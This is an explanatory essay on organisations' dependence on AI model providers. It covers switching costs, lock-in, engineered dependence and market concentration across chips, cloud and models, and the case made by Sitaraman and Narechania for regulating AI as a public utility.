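# Dependence on AI Systems and the Case for Regulating AI as a Utility

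## What dependence on AI means, and what a utility is

A business, public body or person depends on AI when it can no longer do its ordinary work without an AI model, usually one that another company owns and runs. A few companies train the most capable models, called frontier models, and sell access to them over the internet. As more work depends on that access, it has become common to compare AI with electricity and water. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) cites examples of this comparison in remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and in commentary in *Jacobin* and Reuters. In everyday speech, a utility is something that everybody buys by the meter, but the law also imposes duties on the supplier about whom it must serve and on what terms. People disagree about whether AI companies should have such duties.

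OpenWidget, which supplies add-ons for websites, is a small example of dependence on an AI provider. Until August 2026, it offered an AI assistant that ran on a single OpenAI interface, the Assistants API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI closed the interface on 26 August and directed developers to a successor in its *Assistants migration guide*. OpenWidget chose not to support the successor and switched its assistant off a day early. In *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), it told customers that they would lose access to old chats through the product and would have to export any copies they wanted from OpenAI before the deadline. Part of the loss resulted from OpenWidget's decision not to use the replacement, but OpenAI set the timetable.

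Here, OpenAI is the model provider, the company that develops a model and sells access to it. OpenWidget is the deployer, the organisation that builds the model into its own product. A deployer whose entire product runs on one provider's model has more to lose than OpenWidget did.

If the provider triples its price, the deployer can absorb the increase, pass it on or switch providers. Recently, though, list prices have fallen. OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% about five weeks after announcing it (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Only weeks before the cut, start-up leaders were bracing for increases (Riehl, 2026, *Ballooning AI costs have Canadian startups weighing alternatives*). They were wrong about that model, but they had no more say over the cut than they would have had over an increase.

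AI companies routinely retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, after which requests to it fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days, from 30 September to 30 November 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, though its current schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months. When a base model is retired, so are any versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples. Retirement also affects people who use a model through another company's product. Make, which sells workflow automation, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows calling two Claude models would break unless they switched to a replacement.

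A safety fault is harder to deal with because the deployer usually cannot inspect or repair the model. The deployer can wait for the provider to fix it, withdraw its own product, or switch to another model. The provider may also withdraw the model, and OpenAI's notice periods do not apply when safety or compliance requires faster action. Customers may therefore have the least time to switch when a fault is serious.

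### Two kinds of dependence, and two origins

All of these problems ease if another company's model can do the job. Provider dependence means being unable to leave one supplier, so it ends when switching becomes possible. Switching doesn't help with AI dependence, which means being unable to work without AI from any supplier.

Software development is the most likely place to find AI dependence. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, taking over the planning, writing, testing and revision of code while engineers set goals and check results. A software company that works this way and can send its requests to any of three providers has little provider dependence. But if all three went down together, it would need people who could maintain the code by hand, and it might no longer employ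 them. Schieferdecker's argument is conceptual, and measurements of this kind of dependence are scarce. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates in its enterprise AI report *2026* (2026) that companies spend about $34 billion a year on AI coding. That figure is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show how many of the buyers could go back to coding without AI.

Dependence also differs in where it comes from. Much of it arises because the product is useful. A firm hands its coding to AI because the work gets done faster, and after a while its routines depend on the AI. Engineered dependence is dependence that a provider deliberately creates or deepens through product design, pricing or contract terms. Contracts are the clearest example. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use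 or leave with little or no notice, but that the company has increasingly tried to move business customers into multi-year deals. Customers cannot cancel these deals, and they commit to a minimum spend in return for lower rates. A customer who signs has a reason to stay even if Claude is no longer the best model. Calling this dependence engineered does not imply that the deal is improper, since the customer gets a discount and Anthropic, which has promised at least $475 billion for cloud computing, has an ordinary commercial reason to want predictable income.

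It can be hard to tell why a provider restricts access to its models. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans through OpenClaw, an outside agent tool, and began billing that use by the token, the fragment of text by which providers meter their models. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's own coding tool, blamed limited capacity and said the company was putting users of its own products and API first. A provider that wanted to steer customers towards its own tools might have made the same change.

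The two distinctions matter for policy because different remedies address different parts of the problem. A ban on restrictive contracts can reduce engineered dependence on one provider, but it would not replace the software house's missing programmers.

### The layers of the AI industry

*Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud, models and applications. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell processors to cloud companies, which install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model providers rent that power to train and run their models. Deployers pay for access to the models and build applications, which they sell to everyone else. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud layer. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration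 within several layers and across them.

The layers of the AI stack overlap because the same companies operate in several of them. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three have also invested in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its models, according to the company's share prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Amazon and Google also resell Claude, and 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through them (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore deals with a company that is also Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor.

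One layer down, model providers also compete with the companies they supply. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) write in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, built their business around AI, and that nearly all of those relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for the model. These providers also sell their own applications, so a start-up with a coding tool may buy its main input from its main competitor. Menlo estimates that the AI labs' own coding agents take $24 billion of the $34 billion coding market.

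Several models may rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier, a point Marciniak (2026) makes about the market's apparent variety in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. A deployer that switches models may therefore still depend on the same supplier, and one that pays for two models as insurance could lose both in a single cloud failure.

Three firms led sales of AI models to businesses in late 2026. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 69% of what companies spend on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. For API access alone, it estimates Anthropic's share at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that Menlo drew on a September poll of nearly 400 American decision-makers.

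The order of the three is less certain than the list. Menlo, which ranked Anthropic first, has invested in it. An earlier survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending on models, and a16z has invested in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The surveys measured different things at different dates, so both could be right. On 30 November, Google drew more spending than Anthropic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many suppliers. It was Google's first such lead of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) counts Meta as a fourth company at the frontier since October.

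Open-weight models are a partial exception to this arrangement. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Menlo estimates that they account for 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending, largely because they are cheap.

### Switching costs, lock-in and essential inputs

A switching cost is everything a customer spends, loses or risks by moving from one supplier to another, including money, time, data and skills. Switching costs build up on their own as staff learn a system and fit their work to it, and providers can add to them. Lock-in occurs when switching costs exceed what the customer would gain by switching.

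In an invented example of the tripled price discussed earlier, a provider raises a deployer's monthly bill from $10,000 to $30,000, while a rival offers an equally good model for $10,000. Switching would save $240,000 over one year and $480,000 over two. If rewriting the software, testing it again and losing some business during the move would cost $300,000, a firm that looks one year ahead stays, while a firm that looks two years ahead leaves. The provider can make the same calculation and charge customers with a one-year horizon up to $25,000 a month more than its rival before they have reason to leave. Lock-in therefore depends partly on how far ahead a customer can plan, and planning two years ahead is difficult when a list price can fall by 80% in five weeks.

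One defence is multi-homing, which means using two or more competing suppliers at the same time. Anthropic's software moves work among several clouds and four families of chips, which makes the company less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic told investors that building this took years of significant investment. For deployers, having a second supplier may give little protection. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 75 companies had OpenAI's agent tools somewhere in their systems and 52 of them named those tools as their main platform. For Anthropic's equivalent, 45 companies had the tools and 17 named them as their main platform. The protection depends on whether the second supplier could take over the main work, which the survey didn't measure.

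An essential input is something a business or person needs in order to do many other things, and for which no adequate substitute is available in time. "In time" matters a good deal here. If a hospital needs four months to test a new model, an equally good rival is no substitute when the notice period is 60 days. The definition also applies at two levels. One provider's model may be easy enough to replace while frontier models as a group are not. (Competition law has its own, separate test for when a monopolist must share something its rivals need.)

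### Natural monopoly

The classic economic reason for regulating a supplier is natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Write C(Q) for the total cost of producing a quantity Q, and suppose two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂. The condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In a natural monopoly, one firm can produce all the output the market demands for less than two firms would spend in total, however they divided the output between them.

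Natural monopolies usually result from large fixed costs. Suppose training a model costs 10 and serving half the market costs 2. One firm supplying everyone spends 10 + 4 = 14, while two firms spend 12 each, or 24 in all, because the second firm has to train its own model. AI's costs are somewhat similar. By Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

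The condition would fail if chips and electricity were so scarce that one firm had to spend 15 rather than 4 to serve the whole market. Its total would then be 25, and two firms would be cheaper. The formula also assumes that both firms make the same thing, but rival labs train different models and try to outdo each other. And it compares only costs, leaving out what a supplier would charge once it had no competitors.

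### Utility-style regulation and the three views

The category of utilities has always included more than natural monopolies. American law has treated railways, telegraphs, banks, grain elevators and even blacksmiths on similar principles, and Sitaraman describes the test for membership as closer to a family resemblance than a checklist. These businesses tend to sell services that many other activities depend on and to have some feature that weakens competition. That feature may be a cost structure like the one above, a network that becomes more valuable as more people join, or high switching costs, which can give a firm what Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly over its existing customers. On this account, an AI provider could resemble a utility even with several healthy rivals, provided its customers could not switch to them.

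Utility-style regulation is a set of standing rules for firms that supply essential services. A duty to serve requires the firm to supply every customer who meets reasonable published terms. A neutrality rule bars it from favouring its own products, or those of chosen customers, over others that rely on the same service. Under price control, a regulator limits what the firm may charge. One common form, rate-of-return regulation, lets the firm recover its approved costs plus a set return on its invested capital. Structural separation keeps the owner of a service out of businesses that depend on it. Interoperability rules require competing systems to work together, and reliability standards set requirements for keeping the service running. Legislators have combined these rules differently in different industries.

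There are three main views in the debate over regulating AI. The first is that AI should be regulated as a utility, and Sitaraman asks which layers need this and which tools suit each. The second is that competition from rival labs and open-weight models disciplines a provider better than a regulator could. One argument for this, from Patience, is that open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market. The third is that AI needs narrower rules on switching and neutrality. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, and from cutting off a customer because it competes with them, but they do not ask a regulator to set prices. These views overlap. Neutrality was a duty of railways and telegraph companies long before anyone proposed it for AI, and the publications list in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial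 Intelligence* has one paper on AI neutrality and another whose proposals include utility-style regulation.

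## How switching costs arise and how a provider can raise them

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces switching costs to the investment, in equipment or in learning to use a product, that a customer has to partly repeat when it changes supplier. Someone who has learned two software packages can then switch between them freely, but someone who rents equipment pays to return it and start again at every change. Other switching costs, such as those created by an airline's frequent-flyer scheme, do not use up anybody's time or materials.

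### Low prices first, higher prices later

Suppliers in markets like these tend to charge little to win a customer and more once leaving has become costly. Klemperer developed the argument in several papers in 1987, and Farrell and Klemperer reduce it to a model with two periods, two identical suppliers and one customer. Serving the customer costs a supplier c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching suppliers between periods costs the customer s. Neither supplier can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second.

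It is easiest to start from the second year. The rival will not sell for less than c₂, so a customer who leaves pays at least c₂ in price plus s in switching costs. The current supplier can therefore charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer, for a profit of s. In the first year, both suppliers know that whoever wins the customer will earn s later. Each is willing to lose up to s to win, and their bidding drives the first price down to c₁ − s. The two prices and their total are:

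p₁ = c₁ − s

p₂ = c₂ + s

p₁ + p₂ = c₁ + c₂

If serving the customer costs 10 a year and switching suppliers costs 4, the customer pays 6 in the first year and 14 in the second. The total is 20, the same as it would be with no switching cost. This holds even if the customer doesn't foresee the increase, because suppliers competing for the contract lower their first-year price by the amount they expect to gain in the second.

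So lock-in alone does not prove that customers lose money, and Farrell and Klemperer warn against treating every below-cost price as predatory or every high later price as a sign of monopoly. But the customer's total stays at 20 only if the suppliers know, when they bid, how large the switching cost s will be. Suppose the winner finds a way to raise s from 4 to 7 after the customer has signed. It can now charge 17 in the second year, which brings the customer's total to 23. If both suppliers had expected the change, they would have lowered their first-year bids by 3 and the total would have stayed at 20. This is a good economic reason to treat engineered dependence differently from ordinary dependence.

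Customers can lose in other ways as well. Suppliers may spend the expected gain on marketing rather than on discounts. They may also be unable to cut the initial price far enough, since a very low price attracts people who will never pay the full price. Even a discount that passes on the whole gain distorts what people buy. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a printer that sells below cost and needs expensive ink. People buy a better printer than they need and then use it too little. A supplier can also keep the price the same and let quality decline, including the safety of an AI model, which is harder to rule out in a contract than a price increase.

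The low-then-high pattern is clearest when a supplier can charge old and new customers different prices, as it can in individually negotiated contracts. A published price per token applies to everyone, so the provider has to balance the two groups. Klemperer's 1995 survey, *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs*, describes this as a choice between a low price that wins market share and a high price that profits from locked-in customers. A supplier that already has many locked-in customers tends to favor the high price, a tendency economists call the fat-cat effect.

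The fat-cat effect can help newcomers. In the two-firm model in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the firm with attached customers typically serves them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Switching costs then encourage entry, sometimes by less efficient firms. A newcomer that needs a large scale to survive is worse off because it must also win over existing customers. Frontier AI companies probably need that scale to recover their enormous training costs, although a fast-growing market gives them plenty of new customers to compete for.

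### When switching costs lower prices

Klemperer writes that most theoretical models support the intuition that switching costs raise profits, but that there is little convincing evidence from real markets. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, argue that switching costs can lower profits instead. In their model, customers buy repeatedly from firms with somewhat different products and are loyal to the firm they last bought from, though they sometimes switch. This loyalty gives a firm a reason to raise prices for its existing customers, but also a reason to cut prices to win customers who will probably come back.

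In a model by Dubé and colleagues, average prices first fall and then rise as switching costs grow from zero. In one simulation the customer stayed loyal 77% of the time, and the average price was still lower than with no switching cost. The researchers then used supermarket purchases of orange juice and margarine to estimate switching costs at between 15% and 60% of the purchase price. At those levels the model predicted lower prices. When they assumed that firms ignored the future, prices rose at every level of switching cost.

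The same work derives a limit on how much a supplier can add to its price when products are identical and the market has no final year. The supplier can add at most (1 − β)s a month, where s is the customer's switching cost and β is the value today of a dollar received next month. If it adds more, a rival can pay the customer's whole switching cost and earn the money back later. With interest at 1% a month, a switching cost of $500,000 would support a mark-up of only about $5,000 a month. That is far less than in the two-year model, but the limit assumes that a rival can afford the subsidy and expects to keep the customer long enough to recover it. A rival in AI might well doubt that it would keep the customer that long, because the best AI model changes every few months.

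Evidence from telephone services suggests that switching costs raise prices for the customers with the most to lose. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, finds that AT&T and MCI cut their prices when American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers after changing company, with larger cuts on larger contracts. Rhodes (2013), in *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs*, finds that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run. A company that has built its software around one model resembles a large telephone customer, so switching costs will probably raise the price it pays, though casual users could well benefit as providers compete to sign them up.

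### A worked example

Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a month for an AI model, a rival offers to do the same work for 90% less, and switching would cost $500,000. The firm would save $90,000 a month, so it would recover the switching cost in about 5.6 months and be $580,000 ahead after a year. The price gap is realistic. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites average OpenRouter prices between May and September 2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of closed-model performance.

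The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Monthly saving | Cost to recover | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $500,000 | 5.6 months |
| The rival's model is weaker, and checking its work costs $40,000 a month | $50,000 | $500,000 | 10 months |
| The move has a one-in-five chance of failing, which would lose $1 million of business | $72,000 (average) | $700,000 (average) | 9.7 months |
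| The rival halves its price again | $95,000 | $500,000 | 5.3 months |
| The current provider cuts its price by 60% | $30,000 | $500,000 | 16.7 months |
| AI agents do most of the migration work | $90,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 months |

If the extra checking cost $90,000 a month, the firm would never recover its money. A 10% gap in performance may be trivial in a tool that sorts emails but ruinous in one that drafts contracts.

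The average in the failure row assumes that the firm returns to its old provider after a failed move and saves nothing. Outcomes vary widely around that average, because a failed move would cost $1.5 million, or fifteen months of the old bill. A manager who would take the blame for that loss might reasonably stay with the old provider even though leaving is better on average.

A further fall in the rival's price hardly matters here because the rival is already so cheap, but it matters more when the price gap starts small. If a rival cuts its price from $70,000 to $35,000, the payback period for switching falls from 16.7 months to 7.7. Falling prices also give customers a reason to wait, since the cheapest model next quarter may come from a third company and switching now could mean migrating twice.

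If the firm looks only one year ahead, its current provider could keep it by cutting the price to just under $51,700 a month, about five times the rival's $10,000. That figure is the rival's price plus a twelfth of the migration cost.

The last row may be the most important. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can do the work of switching, including matching data formats and testing connections between systems. If so, lock-in that consisted only of this work will disappear, but customers will still be locked in by information about them that the old provider holds and they cannot export.

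### A test for engineered dependence

Farrell and Klemperer advise policymakers to look closely when a firm with market power chooses to have switching costs even though compatibility would cost it no more. For AI, policymakers can apply this advice by asking whether a provider would keep a particular practice if it did not make leaving harder. If so, the switching cost is a by-product; otherwise, the provider is creating dependence deliberately.

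Outsiders can rarely observe whether a provider raised switching costs deliberately, but there are clues. One is that the provider makes it easier for customers to join than to leave. Farrell and Klemperer recount that Gillette and its competitors tried to make blades that fitted one another's razors, while designing razors that accepted only their own blades. An AI provider would be following the same strategy if it built excellent tools for importing data from rivals and poor ones for exporting it. Another clue is that the provider refuses to make switching easier even when doing so would be cheap and useful to customers, since it must then have some other reason for refusing.

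The test identifies a motive, which is a separate matter from harm. A by-product can trap people just as firmly as a deliberate restriction.

#### Memory and chat history

Assistants increasingly record what users tell them and draw on it later. Altman has described a future ChatGPT with "infinite, perfect memory" to Big Technology, a technology publication. In *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, the journalist Kantrowitz (2025) calls memory OpenAI's "real moat" and adds his own prediction that it will create strong switching costs. In the published remarks, Altman talks instead about how useful it would be for an assistant to remember everything.

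Dorri and Zwick (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*. People forget most of what they say to each other, but an AI company can store, search and combine everything users tell its assistant. Dorri and Zwick draw on power-dependence theory, in which one party gains power over another by controlling something the other needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. In this case, the company controls the shared history. A user who relies on an assistant to recall past decisions may become less able to manage without it, and a user who leaves has to teach a new assistant the same preferences again. If the history includes intimate disclosures, losing it also has a psychological effect.

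Dorri and Zwick offer this as propositions for others to test and present no data of their own. They expect the effect to be weaker where users can take their histories with them. They also expect that some memory will help people, but that a great deal of it, kept for years and covering every part of life, will harm them.

By contrast, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the costs of switching between consumer chat tools as negligible because anyone can open another browser tab. It also reports that users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were almost equally satisfied, with average scores between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5. The argument about switching costs is persuasive for a one-off question, but much less so for a user whose assistant has two years of notes on a medical condition, because a different assistant would start without those notes.

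By the test, the switching cost created by memory itself is a by-product, because people want an assistant that remembers, and a provider would build one even if it did not make leaving harder. Withholding a usable copy of what the assistant remembers is a choice, most clearly for logs and saved profiles, which are ordinary files. A provider would find it harder to export what a system has worked out from thousands of conversations and stored in a form that only its own software can use.

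#### Prompts, tests and fine-tuned models

Deployers write prompts, the instructions that accompany each request, and adjust them until a particular model does what they want. They also build up tests for that model's usual mistakes. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to move to another. This cost is a by-product of differences between models, which would exist even if no provider cared about keeping customers. Customers who stay must do much of the same work whenever their provider retires a model, so switching to a rival at that point adds relatively little cost.

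Fine-tuning can also make switching harder. A customer that fine-tunes a closed model usually still has its training examples, but the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's computers. The provider would keep it there even if this didn't affect switching, because handing it over would mean handing over the underlying model. The customer can pay to repeat the training elsewhere. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model instead, it can keep the result.

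#### Caches

When a customer sends the same long document or conversation repeatedly, a provider can store a processed copy, called a cache, and charge less for the repeats. A new provider has no such copy. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares the charges for sending identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had cached them and a Qwen model that had not. The new provider's first charge was about 13 times the old provider's charge for a repeat when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and about 26 times when it was 200,000 tokens long.

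The gap measured the value of the stored copy, and a customer that moved would soon have a cache at the new provider too, so the penalty for leaving isn't severe. Qwen charged 44% less than DeepSeek did to process the same 200,000 tokens for the first time.

Caching passes the test because it saves real computing work. Providers can still choose whether to give customers the whole saving or keep some of it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that where switching costs are already high, a cache may be worth more to a provider as a way to keep customers than as a reason to cut prices immediately.

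#### Agent tools

An AI agent has to call other software, for example to search a database or send an invoice, and providers have used different formats for these calls. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that moving between formats still takes adapter work. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, removes some of this work, but login systems and the choice of models remain partly specific to each provider. Many providers also offer to store an agent's memory and index the customer's documents for the agent to search, which makes it harder to switch because the customer has to move that data too.

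In this case, the result of the test can change over time. It is normal for a provider to use a private format when no standard exists, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason for keeping that format once a standard is available that works as well and costs no more. Customers would want hosted storage anyway for its convenience, so the test should focus on whether they can retrieve their data when they leave, and in what condition.

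#### Staff habits, bundles and defaults

Employees learn which requests an assistant handles well and where it tends to go wrong. The effort this takes is a learning cost, so a firm that has trained its staff on two assistants can switch between them with little further effort. The habit of using AI continues when a firm changes provider, so it adds to dependence on AI rather than to switching costs.

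Companies encourage the habit of using AI assistants by building them into software people already use. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of such designs from 53 programs and apps over four months. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the conversation list, where users could not remove it. WhatsApp added Meta's assistant to the search bar that people used to find contacts and messages. The collection reflects the software the researchers themselves used, and they do not claim that the companies meant any harm. A company might want such placement to increase use or to justify a higher subscription price. It seems more likely to deepen dependence on AI than to keep people from leaving a provider, although the assistant in the best position is often the company's own.

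Bundling can make it even harder for customers to leave. Hopkins and colleagues say that a model provider can lock in developers by packaging its model with developer tools and deployment systems. A customer that uses the whole package may have to replace all of it to change one part, in which case a rival that sells only a model has little to offer. Much of a bundle's convenience is real, because parts designed together often work better together. One way to apply the test is to ask whether the provider also sells the parts separately, at a reasonable price, and lets them work with other companies' products.

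#### Committed spending

When customers commit to spending in advance, as in Anthropic's discounted multi-year deals, the contract creates the switching cost. The provider's income is predictable because the customer cannot leave, so the deal fails the test even if the provider's motive is ordinary.

A discount in return for a long-term or exclusive contract may still be a fair exchange. Farrell and Klemperer cite models in which long-term contracts prevent wasteful switching and leave people better off overall. They also cite models in which exclusive contracts shut out a newcomer that cannot survive on one or two customers. Once enough buyers have signed that the newcomer cannot survive, the rest lose nothing by signing too, so the incumbent need not pay them to do it. The same discount could therefore be harmless from a small provider but damaging from one that had already signed most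 of the market.

### Introductory offers and what comes after them

AI companies have offered their products to institutions and new markets free or at very low prices. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Within a week, Anthropic offered Claude to the government for $1. Google followed with a price of 47 cents per agency. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a low-priced subscription, and gave American schoolteachers a version of ChatGPT that is free until June 2027.

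A dollar cannot cover the cost of serving a federal agency, so these prices fit the first half of the two-year model. A provider seeking publicity or goodwill in Washington might also charge a dollar, so the motive cannot be inferred from the price alone. The second half of the model concerns renewal, when the agency has trained its staff and connected its systems. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study by Greenstein of mainframe purchases in the 1970s, which found that federal agencies tended to return to the vendor they already had, even after allowing for how well its machines suited them. A buyer can protect itself by committing to ignore its switching costs when it compares bids, which forces the incumbent to offer a better price.

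A provider that sells cheaply to an institution can also gain customers outside it, because pupils and officials may keep using the same product elsewhere. In Britain, NAPP Pharmaceuticals charged hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged for patients in the community, where hospital use led to later sales. The Office of Fair Trading found that rivals had great difficulty entering the hospital market, and it capped the community price at five times the hospital price.

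Price and limit changes in 2026 do not yet show a general shift from low prices to high ones. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Anthropic began billing OpenClaw use separately, which made a service more expensive for existing subscribers, but this does not establish that the company was exploiting lock-in.

Falling prices can also conceal the pattern. Suppose the cost of serving a customer drops from 10 in the first year to 2 in the second, and switching costs 3. The two-year model gives prices of 7 and then 5. The customer's bill falls by 2, although it is now paying 3 more than the service costs. To tell whether a provider is taking advantage of locked-in customers, it is more useful to compare its price with what a rival would charge for equivalent work in the same month than with what the customers paid last year.

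A provider would be more likely to raise prices if market growth slowed or it ran short of cash. Farrell and Klemperer's analysis implies that prices stay lower while a market is growing quickly, because firms compete to win new customers. They also cite Chevalier and Scharfstein, who found that during recessions the most financially constrained supermarket chains raised their prices relative to other chains, giving up future customers for immediate income. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could be tempted to do the same if its revenue fell short.

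## The case for regulating AI as a utility

Utility regulation would prevent a company from making up a revenue shortfall by charging locked-in customers as much as they would pay. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has made the fullest case for treating AI this way, in his October 2026 essay and in a 2024 law review article with Tejas Narechania of the University of California, Berkeley. Sitaraman and Narechania argue that a few companies control the layers of the industry on which everyone else builds, and that American law dealt with similar businesses before there was an electricity grid. They also expect the rules to be easier to pass now than after those companies grow more powerful.

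### A test based on resemblance

Sitaraman sees a family resemblance among utilities. They usually sell a means to other ends, as a railway does for a farmer taking grain to market. They also tend to sell services rather than goods, which matters because services can't be resold. If a seller refuses to supply a machine, the customer may find one secondhand, but a passenger refused by a railway can't buy a journey that someone else has already taken.

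Besides natural monopoly, network effects and functional monopoly, Sitaraman lists two other features that weaken competition: an oligopoly in which a few firms can efficiently serve everybody, and a need for suppliers to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders. A functional monopoly can develop well after the first sale. A bank might choose among four AI providers when it signs a contract but have no real choice three years later, because its software depends on one provider's model.

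The test's main weakness is that it has no threshold. Spreadsheets are an input to most office work and are costly to replace, yet hardly anyone wants them regulated as a utility. A legislator can use the test to decide what to look for, but must still judge how much of it is enough to justify regulation.

### Chips, cloud and models

Competition is weakest in chips, but they fit the test for utility regulation least well. Narechania and Sitaraman report that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest chips, which cost up to $200 million each. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had an estimated 58.5% of its market in 2022, and estimates from 2023 gave Nvidia between 80% and 95% of the market for AI processors. Suppliers with this much market power can choose their customers. TSMC put Apple ahead of other buyers during a shortage, and Nvidia reportedly allocated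 chips partly according to how excited it was about the final customer.

But a chip is a good, which buyers can stockpile and resell. An American regulator would also struggle to impose a duty to serve on factories in Taiwan. For this layer, Narechania and Sitaraman put more weight on subsidies, such as the $52.7 billion that Congress committed to semiconductors in 2022.

Cloud computing is a much better fit. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) points out that Americans use it to claim benefits, file taxes, book doctors' appointments and bank. It is plainly a service, and data centres cost so much that few newcomers can build them. Switching providers is also hard. Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses for which even a 20% discount would not justify a move, and the "egress fees" that some cloud companies charge customers for taking their data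 out. They also cite a 2021 estimate by a16z that fifty leading software companies could recover about $100 billion in market value by running their own computers instead of renting. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested as early as 1961 that computing might become a public utility like the telephone system.

Models are harder to classify. They are becoming an input to many activities. A closed model is a service, but an open-weight model is closer to a good because the customer can keep a copy. Utility regulation at this layer would therefore mostly apply to companies that sell access to models.

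Narechania and Sitaraman expect only one or a few models to survive in each field. Training is expensive, and a model already in use gathers data from its users, which can improve it and attract more users. Narechania has argued that this gives machine learning the features of a natural monopoly, though defenders of competition dispute that. Events since 2024 support only part of the prediction. Three companies still receive most of what businesses spend on deploying AI. But Menlo Ventures now ranks Anthropic first, while Narechania and Sitaraman's account of the market for models centres on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Anthropic's rise would be surprising if early leads reinforced themselves as strongly as the argument implies.

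Functional monopoly is a better ground for regulating model providers, because it requires only that customers find it hard to leave. That ground would disappear if AI agents made it easy to switch models, though the argument for regulating the cloud companies would remain. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can do much to reduce dependence on the cloud companies, since anyone who runs one at scale will probably rent computers from the same few firms.

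### What the tools would require

Structural separation would be the largest change for a model provider. OpenAI could sell access to its models or sell applications such as ChatGPT, but not both. The aim is to stop a provider from using its position as a supplier against customers it also competes with. Narechania and Sitaraman describe complaints that Amazon's cloud business copied its customers' products and sold its own versions, a practice known as strip mining. They fear that model providers will do the same, and that investors will then stop funding start-ups in what venture capitalists call the "kill zone" around a dominant platform.

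Separation would also end any benefits of running both businesses together. For example, a provider that runs its own application learns directly where its model fails. For a similar reason, Narechania and Sitaraman would not yet separate chips from cloud computing, one layer down, because designing the two together may bring real benefits. They compare the question to the earlier dispute over whether cable companies should open their lines to rival internet providers. The companies had technical arguments for keeping control but also a commercial interest in making them, and outsiders found it hard to judge how much of the case was technical and how much was commercial.

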